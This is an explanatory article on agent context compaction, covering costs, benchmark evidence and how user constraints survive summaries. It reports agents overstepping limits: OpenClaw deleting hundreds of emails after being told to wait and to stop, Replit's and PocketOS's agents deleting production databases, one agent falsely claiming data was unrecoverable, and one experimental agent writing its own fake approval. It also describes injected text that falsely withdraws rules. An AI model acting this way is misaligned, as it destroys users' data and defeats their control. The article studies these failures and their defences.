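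The researchers report the gap without a margin of error, which would depend on how much the gap varied between tasks. If the difference between the two windows had a standard deviation of 10 points across the 42 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3 points either way, and the lead after 12 hours would be fairly secure. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the interval would be 4.5 points either way and just include zero. The lead at every checkpoint adds little evidence, because the checkpoints follow the same runs and a run's best score never falls.

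For the same reason, the score measures progress more than reliability. If an agent breaks its program in the tenth hour, its best score doesn't change. The result suggests that a larger window helps an agent produce better work, but not that it prevents serious mistakes.

### Fewer compactions or more evidence in view

With a larger window, the harness compacts the context less often, so the agent loses fewer details and spends less time rereading files. The model also has more of the original material in context at each step, so it can compare its latest test result with one from 200 steps earlier.

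The gap shrank slightly as the agent with the smaller window compacted again and again. If every compaction did lasting damage, the gap should have grown. The agent may have been able to recover from bad summaries, since it still had its files and kept getting feedback from the judge on how well it was doing. But the gap could also have shrunk because the leading agent had less room to improve.

A harness with reversible folding could help separate the two explanations. An agent using it with a 200,000-token window would keep little in context but could restore any old result. If it performed as well as the million-token agent, lost details were probably the problem. If it still did worse, the model probably benefits from having the evidence in context.

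Salle and colleagues found no clear threshold effect, but their samples were too small to reveal a difference of four or five points, so this result doesn't contradict *EdgeBench*.

### Tasks that never fill the window

Belcak and colleagues conclude from other experiments that long contexts are unnecessary. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of agent tasks, first with the full history and then with context limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. After each compaction, the agent received the original task again with the model's account of its current work, its plan, the requirements for finishing, and any facts it still needed. They found that selecting what the remaining work required was better than summarising the past evenly.

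Across 22 settings for each model, compaction changed the success rate by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also tried compacting after every action, which kept the largest context in a typical run to 7,000–9,000 tokens. On both sets of tasks tested this way, Opus 4.5 did at least as well as it did with its full history, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2.0 points on one and 3.3 on the other.

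The exception was FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Both models scored 1.3 to 3.7 points lower across all four context limits. The losses are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that compaction is riskier for search agents.

These experiments can't show what a million-token window adds, because none of the full histories exceeded 200,000 tokens and most were far shorter. With a limit of 48,000 tokens, the typical run on the coding, command-line and FRAMES tasks never compacted.

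Belcak and colleagues also tested long documents, comparing a model given the whole text with an agent that searched the text in a file and read short passages. On BABILong, whose texts range from 64,000 to a million tokens, searching raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 70.7% to 94.0%. They report that the model without search received every text in full, but the token counts seem too low for that. It processed 69.4 million tokens for 550 questions, or about 126,000 each. If the questions were spread evenly over the five text lengths, the average would be at least 250,000. The longest texts were probably cut short or rejected, so much of the gap may be unrelated to how well the model uses a long context.

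A fairer comparison uses 100 questions about documents of around 100,000 tokens, which fit into both models' windows. Searching the documents instead of reading everything at once raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 65% to as much as 84%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 82% to 83%.

### Searches that end too early

A model can also stop working well long before its window is full. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave search questions to four open-weight models with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As runs got longer, the models more often gave up, or gave a wrong answer while stating that it was unconfirmed.

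Long runs tend to involve hard questions, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the context caused the early stops. But the models also stopped early on questions they answered correctly in most other attempts. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed searches in their history generally stopped early more often. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, with failed searches in place of wrong answers.

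Asking the agent to continue hardly helped. With up to two such requests, the share of BrowseComp runs in which GLM-4.7 gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the context made much more difference, as these BrowseComp results for Qwen3.5-397B show:

| When the harness summarised | Correct | Gave up or uncertain and wrong | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
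| Never | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 |
| At 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 41.7 |
| At 48,000 tokens | 45.2% | 7.2% | 26.4% | 50.6 |
| At 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |

Summarising at 64,000 tokens raised accuracy by ten percentage points. Lower thresholds mostly changed how the agent failed. It gave up less often but reached the 100-turn limit more often. A larger window wouldn't have helped the agent that never summarised, because it ended every run with a response before filling its 256,000-token window.

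The agents that summarised also searched at least about twice as much, which accounts for part of their advantage. The researchers therefore gave the agent with the full history several attempts at each question, discarded those that ended in uncertainty, and took the most common answer. On one benchmark, where few runs ended early, this did at least as well as the best method of shortening the context with the same number of tool calls. On BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, shortening the context still did better.

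### Whether stronger models need more history

Opus 4.8 did better with a larger window, while the open models in these searches did better with a shorter context. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*. In their system, AdaCoM, a small model edits the context after each of the agent's steps and can delete, rewrite or merge any message. They trained a separate small model for each of four agents, rewarding it mainly for the agent's correct answers.

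The table shows the results on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus:

| Agent | Full history | With AdaCoM | Average context after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 35.3% | 7,000 tokens |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 36.7% | 5,200 tokens |
| Kimi K2 | 18.6% | 36.2% | 3,400 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 26.2% | 1,900 tokens |

The managers kept more history for the agents that did better on their own. Yi and colleagues conclude that stronger agents benefit from keeping more of the original record, while weaker ones need heavier pruning. When they used the managers with other agents, each manager generally worked best with an agent about as strong as the one it had trained with.

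This evidence is weaker than the neat ordering suggests, because it comes from only four agents, two of which were almost equally good. The researchers also measured an agent's strength by how well it answered these questions with its full history in the context. So the pattern may show only that agents that handle a long history well benefit from keeping more of it.

That narrower reading fits most of the other results. Opus 4.8 handles a million tokens fairly well and gained from having them, while the open models in the study by Xia and colleagues stopped working well at much shorter lengths and gained from having less context. Training may also change how much history a model can use. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent model on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens and raised its BrowseComp score from 27% to 34%, though they call this result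 preliminary.

One result seems to contradict the idea that weaker models need harder pruning. Belcak and colleagues also gave five smaller open-weight models a context limit of 16,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified, and all five did worse than with their full history. Qwen3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its wordy output left little room for work between compactions.

The results may differ because those five models wrote their own summaries, whereas AdaCoM's managers were trained to prune context. When Yi and colleagues had GLM-4.5-Air summarise its own history at every step, its accuracy fell from 32.6% to 11.6%. With untrained managers, three of the four agents also did slightly or much worse than with no manager. A weaker model may therefore need a short context but be unable to write a good one for itself.

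None of this tests the explanation at a million tokens. AdaCoM's edited contexts averaged at most 7,000 tokens, and *EdgeBench* compared two windows for only one model. A better test would repeat that comparison with several models of different strengths on the same tasks.

### What a full window costs

In the earlier 300-step example, the model processes about 135 million tokens of old history if the harness keeps everything. If the harness compacts the context to 15,000 tokens each time it reaches 150,000, the total is about 23 million, or 24 million including the six calls that write the summaries.

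Caching makes the difference in price much smaller than the difference in tokens. The table uses the same Claude Fable 5.2 prices as before. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it uses the standard prices per million tokens given by Belcak and colleagues, which are $4 for fresh input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output.

| Method | Tokens read | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 135 million | $34 | $57 |
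| Compact from 150,000 to 15,000 | 24 million | $16 | $15 |

These totals include writing six summaries of 15,000 tokens, but exclude cache storage charges and the agent's ordinary output, which costs the same either way. For Fable 5.2, the calculation uses an assumed output price of five times the fresh input price, the same ratio as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real cost of a full window with GPT-5.6 Sol would be higher, because its standard price applies only up to 272,000 tokens.

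Without caching, the two methods would cost about $1,080 and $196 at Fable 5.2's prices. Compaction breaks the cache, but doing this six times adds little to the bill, because processing a new 15,000-token summary at full price costs 12 cents. Breaking the cache matters more for a system like AdaCoM, which may edit the context after every step. The provider may also delete the cached text if the agent waits too long for a tool. The next step can then cost up to $7.20 with the full history, but no more than $1.20 with 150,000 tokens.

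Compaction may not save money in short runs. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the total cost of running Opus 4.5 from $420 to between $296 and $380, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Sol from $168 to between $184 and $203. Belcak and colleagues report much larger savings, up to 8.8 times on agent tasks, but these are estimates based on what providers could charge if they served only short contexts. The estimates have some basis in measurement, since serving three open models on the same hardware with a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 made each generated token 3.6 to 7 times more expensive.

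A long context also slows the model down. On a small local computer, several open models took about twice as long to write each token at the longest contexts as at the shortest. Suppose a model starts at 50 tokens per second and writes 500 tokens per step for 300 steps. The writing would take 50 minutes at constant speed, but about 75 minutes if the time per token gradually doubled. Ruan and colleagues measured 101 seconds per summary, so six summaries would take about 10 minutes, and compaction might save some time overall.

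*EdgeBench* gave both agents the same number of hours, so the 4.4-point lead already accounts for any difference in speed, but not for the difference in cost.

### Which runs gain

Most agent runs are too short to gain anything from a larger window. A bug fix that uses 30,000 tokens goes the same way whether the limit is 200,000 or a million.

A larger window is most likely to help when a run goes well beyond 200,000 tokens, the model can use a long context, and old details remain useful. For example, an agent that spends a day improving a program may need to know exactly what it tried in the first hour and how each attempt scored. The best available estimate for such work is a gain of about four or five points out of 100, with input and summaries costing perhaps two to four times as much.

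A larger window is likely to be a waste for web searches with a model that tends to give up, and compacting the context earlier may work better. A long document doesn't require a large window either if the agent can search it and the answer depends on a few passages. If the answer depends on nearly every line, the agent can't rely on search, but splitting the text among separate calls may still work better than loading it all at once.

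Runs that last for days will outgrow even a million-token window. If an agent uses 3,000 tokens per step and compacts its context to 15,000 tokens whenever it reaches a limit, then over 3,000 steps it would compact 9 times with a limit of a million tokens, compared with 66 times with a limit of 150,000. It would still need good summaries and notes, but each would have to last for about 330 steps instead of 45.

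## Whether the user's instructions survive a long run

A side constraint is an instruction about how an agent may do a task, not what it should produce. "Tell Sarah I'll be late" sets a task, and "show me every email before you send it" is a side constraint. Removing a side constraint leaves the goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable, according to *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The constraint applies until the user changes or withdraws it, or the situation it covers ends.

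Side constraints can limit what the agent does ("don't send anything yourself") or what information it handles ("don't open the confidential folder"). They can also specify how the agent works ("search the web before every answer"), which of several equally good options it chooses, or what form its replies take.

A lost side constraint is harder to notice than a lost goal, because the agent can still make progress on the task, perhaps faster than before. The harness may also drop the constraint as irrelevant when it compacts the context. If the constraint appeared only in the user's message, as the restriction on the billing folder did in the earlier example, the agent can't look it up afterwards.

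### An agent told to wait

Wang and colleagues began with an experiment modelled on a real incident from early 2026, in which an agent deleted its user's emails. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the context into a summary once it passed 100,000. The agent then continued from that summary and a short message, such as "Keep going", that did not approve any deletions. The delete tool worked without further checks, so the instruction was the only safeguard.

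The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the rule, even though the summary prompt included a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

These 100 sessions come from only 20 separate runs, because the researchers continued each run's summary with five different messages. Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%). Losing the rule seems to have made deletion much more likely, though the agent deleted nothing in most of the sessions without it.

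When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summaries may have contributed to these failures, because restating the rule didn't correct their other errors. At least one summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

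### How many constraints a summary keeps

To test more kinds of constraint, Wang and colleagues built a set of tests called ConPact. They added one of 15 constraints to the first user message of a long history, had a harness compact the history, and asked a judge model whether the constraint was still there. The histories contained about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often the constraint survived:

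| Method of compaction | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary by Gemma-4-E4B | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Summary by Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a prompt that asks for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
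| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a prompt that asks for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline average of 17% is a poor guide to any particular harness. It includes two methods that don't write summaries, one of which keeps only the last five turns and so is bound to lose a rule from the first message. Without those two methods, the average is 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, the most capable model in the comparison, kept nearly every constraint in web research when the prompt asked for them, but very few in chat.

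The chat histories were unusually hard because each one joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser had some reason to treat an early instruction as part of a conversation that was over. But the 100,000-token research histories were continuous runs, and the open-weight models still lost at least 80% of the constraints in them. These models' summaries were usually only a few hundred tokens long.

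A constraint's position made a large difference to whether it survived compaction. With gpt-oss-120b and the prompt that asked for constraints, 36% survived in the tool-use histories when they came in the first message, 57% when they came in the middle, and 80% when they came in the last message before compaction. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22% with the same model and the general prompt. Repeating a constraint also helped, but mainly up to about the tenth time. Users can therefore make a constraint more likely to survive, but they can't rely on it surviving.

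The researchers also collected 126 constraints from real descriptions of software problems, together with records of agents working on those problems. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Yet when a model had to choose between following and breaking a constraint, it chose correctly 80 to 86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93 to 98% when the constraint was in view. Even the method that kept 0.8% of the constraints reached 80%. Many of these constraints presumably require what a competent programmer would do anyway. Losing a constraint matters most when it forbids something the agent would otherwise do.

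### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this kind of rule by following each one with a request that would break it. For example, a company forbids emails to outside addresses, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

In tests of seven models, agents given a rule never broke it when they had the full history. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. Agents that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. The experiment's 1,323 episodes cover seven conditions, so each of these rates comes from 189 episodes.

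Violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or the region in which to run software, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Because of their training, models often refuse to break general safety rules even when no one has stated them.

The results also depended heavily on the model that wrote the summary. Chen had three models write summaries for one another and measured how often the agent then broke a company rule:

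| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 seldom broke a rule when it worked from its own summary, but did so about half the time with a summary from either of the other models. Chen's conclusion that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failures is too strong, because the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. Each cell in the table also comes from only 15 runs. Still, the table suggests that a developer who switches to a cheaper summariser should check which rules it keeps as well as how well the agent scores.

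Chen's summaries had to be very short, which probably makes the 30% figure higher than it would be in many harnesses. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15. But repeated compaction was much worse than a single round, and violations reached 78% after four rounds. Chen also shows that someone who controls material the agent reads can deliberately make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

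In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the full history, a summary that kept the rules, or a summary that omitted them, to separate the effect of shortening the context from that of losing the rules. In one simulated task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a faulty program, but needed the release owner's approval before doing so. Across four such tasks and five models, agents broke the rules in none of 100 runs with the full history, none of 100 with the summary that kept the rules, and 87 of 100 with the summary that omitted them.

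Shortening the history was therefore harmless in these tasks as long as the rules were kept. The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the 87% doesn't estimate how often ordinary compaction causes violations. They also chose the four tasks with the highest violation rates out of ten, and the rate across all ten was 62%. In an earlier experiment with six other tasks, agents broke the rules in 9.3% of runs when the forbidden action was available, even when they could still see the rules.

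### Rules in long runs and real sessions

Salle and colleagues, who found that compaction had little effect on scores, also tracked whether the user's rules survived repeated compaction. In ProgramBench, where agents rebuilt a program, the user's first message told them not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. Although the summarization prompt asked for lasting constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. A rule dropped from one summary is unlikely to reappear in a later one.

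Part of this rise probably comes from differences between the models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The two GPT models also compacted much more often, so they account for more of the late summaries. A single run may therefore lose rules less steadily than the average across runs.

Results were better in real coding sessions. The researchers found 269 constraints that were still in force in 44 sessions between users and coding agents, and checked whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries preserved 81%, or about 75% according to a second judge model. They dropped 6% of feature requests, which say what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change. An agent can often work out from its files what it was building, but the files rarely show that the user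 wanted to review each stage.

### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Wang and colleagues counted only side constraints, while Salle and colleagues also counted detailed requirements for the product. A summary that omitted those requirements would be of little use for continuing the task. In real sessions, the two groups most like side constraints had a survival rate of about 63 or 64%, much lower than 81%.

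The models and histories also differed. The 17% figure combines an average of about 50% for GPT-5.4-mini's summaries with one of about 6% for the other six methods, which used open-weight models or kept almost nothing. ConPact put the constraint at the start of a long history, where it was least likely to survive, and most of the text after it was unrelated. In the real sessions, users gave constraints at various points, and most concerned the work in progress. Those sessions ran in Claude Code, whose summaries may be longer and better than those in ConPact.

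Neither figure is therefore a general survival rate. A capable model may keep most rules through one compaction and still lose many over a long run.

It is also unclear how often losing a rule leads to a violation in ordinary work. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Violations were more common for dropped rules in both settings, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

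The ProgramBench rates are much lower than Chen's, partly because Chen always followed the rule with a request that would break it. In real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Ying and colleagues also found no violations when the agent could not take the forbidden action, even if it had lost the rules. A lost rule may therefore do no harm for hours, until the agent reaches a step where the rule applies.

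### Whether a window that never compacts solves the problem

With a large enough context window, the harness can leave the user's instruction in place, word for word. The model still has to apply it, possibly after hundreds of thousands of tokens of other material.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 100,000-token histories, again giving gpt-oss-120b a choice between following and breaking a constraint. With no constraint in the history, it chose the compliant option about half the time. With the constraint in the first message of the full history, it complied 59 to 71% of the time. When the constraint came after a short summary, immediately before the question, it complied 94% to nearly 100% of the time. The model could follow these constraints but often didn't when they were far back in a long context.

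A more realistic test let the model write its own response or call a tool, using six of the constraints:

| What the model received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 28% |
| Compacted history that originally contained the constraint | 32% |
| Full history with the constraint in the first message | 73% |
| Compacted history followed by the constraint | 99.7% |

Keeping the full history worked much better than ordinary compaction, but not as well as compacting it and then restating the constraint. Two smaller models barely benefited from having the constraint at the start of the full history. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied 45.7% of the time when the constraint was included and 44.5% when it wasn't.

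These histories nearly filled the models' windows, which held about 130,000 to 140,000 tokens. A frontier model with a million-token window might handle 100,000 tokens far better, and the newest ones are very good at finding old text when asked. But as in the earlier folder example, nobody asks the agent to look for the rule at the step where it applies.

Over a long run, models may also stop obeying prohibitions sooner than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules during a simulated software investigation. Three required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included the incident number. Of the four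 models with enough data to compare the two kinds of rule, three showed this difference, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution. In the statistical analysis, failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, while the number of turns made no clear difference. Attention dilution doesn't explain why requirements held up so much better than prohibitions. The model may be copying its earlier responses, so that each incident number it includes makes the next one more likely, and each use of bullet points makes another violation more likely.

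This is limited evidence about serious prohibitions, such as a ban on revealing passwords. Models tend to use bullet points, and the final request was for a detailed incident report, where bullet points are common. Gamage describes the rules as representative of those in system messages, but in the experiment the agent read them in a file. The contexts also reached only about 35,000 tokens, so the results don't show what happens at a million.

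Long contexts can even change behaviour that doesn't depend on an instruction in the context. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful requests with up to 200,000 tokens of filler. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% with no filler to about 40% with the most. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 continued to refuse most requests.

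By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean that it did more harm. For these figures, the study added random tokens after the request, which is unlike anything an agent normally reads. These models are also out of date. The study mainly shows that a safety test with short inputs can't establish how a model will behave with long ones.

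Newer tests find similar problems in ordinary conversations. In *DIAL* (2026), an instruction given only in the first message had largely lost its effect by the tenth turn. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) treats remembering a constraint and applying it as separate abilities, and tests whether a model sticks to one under ordinary social pressure from the user.

Avoiding compaction therefore prevents a summary from deleting the rule, but doesn't ensure that the model follows it. None of these experiments tested a current frontier agent with a rule hundreds of thousands of tokens back. The longest runs will have to compact their context anyway.

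### Keeping rules separate from the history

The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint. When Wang and colleagues added this request to the general prompt, retention in chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, but both models still lost most of the constraints.

A better method is to record the rules before compaction and keep them separate from the summary. The version that Wang and colleagues tested works as follows:

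1. After each user message, a small model reads it, together with the assistant's previous message and the current list of constraints.
2. The small model looks for instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later.
3. It writes each new constraint as one sentence, and the harness adds it to the list.
4. After every compaction, the harness places the whole list after the summary.

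This method preserved 90–95% of the constraints in the three kinds of history. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. The small model took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens, and the main model needed no extra training.

The test in step 2 could miss some of the most important rules in a long run. "Don't change the billing folder" may apply only to the current task, so the small model might discard it even if the task has days left to run. The model also reads only what the user writes, so it misses rules in a company's policy document. And the method has no step for removing a rule, so if the user forbids deletions and later approves them, the ban will stay on the list.

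Chen tested a similar remedy called pinning, in which the harness keeps the exact wording of each rule, puts it back after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, so pinning didn't make them refuse too much. However, pinning works only for explicitly stated rules. Agents also still broke pinned rules in 10 to 17% of runs when text in their context falsely claimed that the operator had withdrawn them.

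Keeping the first message word for word, as some harnesses do, also prevented violations in Chen's tests, but this protects only the rules the user included in that message.

The system message offers similar protection, because harnesses usually keep it unchanged. When Chen put the rule there, compaction caused no additional violations. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool result. But the developer normally writes the system message before the run begins, so the harness would have to add any instructions the user gives later. The best time to do this is during compaction, which discards the cached history anyway.

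Models can also become less likely to follow rules in the system message. *IHDec* (2026) tested a model that receives an extra signal showing which text comes from the system message. The model followed that message's rules less often when the user contradicted them, and least often after two contradictions in the same conversation.

A harness that never compacts could repeat the rules at the end of the context. A 47-token reminder at each of 300 steps would add about 14,000 tokens, less than 2% of the 900,000 in the earlier example, and wouldn't interfere with caching. Gamage recommends such periodic reminders. They may well help, since compliance was so high when the constraint came last, but the inbox agent sometimes deleted emails just after a reminder.

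The harness can enforce some rules without relying on the model. In the inbox experiment, it could have blocked the delete tool until the user approved, regardless of what the summary contained. Software can't easily enforce instructions such as relying on original sources or leaving a document's style alone, so the agent still needs to have these in its context and follow them.

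## What happens when an agent acts with a user's credentials

An agent that sorts email, updates customer records or publishes software needs access to somebody's accounts. The user usually gives it a credential, such as a password, key or token. The agent then has delegated authority, meaning it can act in the user's name and do anything the credential allows.

The service receives the agent's request and the user's credential, but not the conversation in which the user explained what the agent should and shouldn't do. If the credential is valid and covers the request, the service carries it out as if the user had ordered it. Abdelwahab, who works for the hosting company Railway, described this after an agent deleted a customer's database in April 2026. The agent's request was authenticated, so Railway's system treated it like a command from a developer or an automated script.

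The logs may not reveal the mistake afterwards either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that if planted text leads an agent to send data to the wrong place, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### What the credential permits, what the user meant and what the agent believes

Suppose a user connects an agent to a mailbox and asks it to suggest which messages to delete. The credential may permit reading, sending and deleting, although the user meant to allow only reading. If a summary has dropped part of the request, the agent may try to delete the messages itself. A credential that permits deletion would let the attempt succeed, while a read-only credential would cause an error.

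In their six-task experiment, Ying and colleagues separately varied whether the agent still had the user's rules in its context and whether it could take a forbidden action. The table shows how often agents broke the rules, with 300 runs in each cell:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules removed | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros are true by definition, because a run counted as a violation only if a forbidden action took effect. Restricting a credential is still worthwhile because the restriction works regardless of what is in the model's context or which action it attempts. Keeping the rules in the context also greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

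Time pressure mattered less. When the rules were missing and the forbidden action was available, adding an urgent deadline or a similar demand raised the violation rate from 49% to 61%, though one of the five models broke the rules slightly less often under pressure. The 55%, like the 87% in their compaction test, isn't an estimate of how often real agents break rules.

### How the risk grows over a long run

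If every action has the same small chance q of doing harm, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in n actions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an irreversible mistake, the risk of at least one such mistake is 1% over 100 actions and 39% over 5,000. Keeping the risk at 1% over 5,000 actions would require a chance of about 1 in 500,000 per action. The same arithmetic applies to task success, but an agent can often repair a mistake in its work, whereas it can't take back an email it has sent.

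Most actions can't do lasting harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and about 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 5,000 actions would include about 40 irreversible ones. If an agent got one in 80 of its irreversible actions wrong, its q would be 1 in 10,000. A model classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to undo. An agent that handles correspondence or payments may well take irreversible actions more often.

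The value of q can also change during a run. It may rise because compaction has dropped a rule, the agent has gained access to more accounts, or the person supervising it has stopped paying attention. It may fall because the user has corrected early misunderstandings and the remaining steps are routine. Suppose q is 1 in 10,000 for the first 2,500 actions, then rises tenfold for the next 2,500 because compaction dropped a rule. The chance of harm over all 5,000 actions is 94%, compared with 39% if q stays constant. If q falls tenfold instead, the chance is 24%.

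The formula gives the chance that an agent commits at least one harmful act, not the amount of damage. Harmful acts tend to come in groups, since an agent that wrongly treats deleting emails as permitted will probably delete more than one.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It began deleting messages anyway. A screenshot that Willison describes shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed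 OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue says the agent lost her instruction during compaction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger it. The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that compaction can cause this, though not that it did here. Yue said another possible cause was that she had missed something when removing instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files.

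Losing the first instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. It may have judged badly, or the harness may not have passed her messages to the model until the model had finished a series of steps. The problem with permissions is clearer, because the agent only needed to read her email to make suggestions, but it could also delete messages.

Afterwards the agent apologised and said it had saved a rule to its memory requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. This might help next time, but again only if the harness loads the rule and the model follows it.

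### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live production database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes by the agent. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

The agent later wrote that it had panicked and violated explicit instructions. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model accused of a mistake can produce a plausible confession whatever actually happened. We therefore can't tell whether the freeze was still in its context when it deleted the data. It showed poor judgment at least in telling Lemkin something false about recovery without checking. Its permissions were also far too broad, because an agent doing development work could change the production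 database. Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

A similar case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's version of events. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was working on a test copy of the company's system when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would allow it, and found one in an unrelated file. In nine seconds it deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups.

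Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* is based on a post Crane wrote while the data was still missing. The newest separate backup was three months old, and rental businesses had no record of the bookings of customers arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered all the data.

From this account, the agent seems to have judged badly rather than lost context. It assumed without checking that the deletion would affect only the test system. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it quoted a standing rule against destructive commands, so the rule was probably in its context all along.

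Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and he says he didn't know it could also delete storage. According to him, Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations, and its system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. He had reason to emphasize his suppliers' mistakes over his own, but Railway did change how it handles deletions.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

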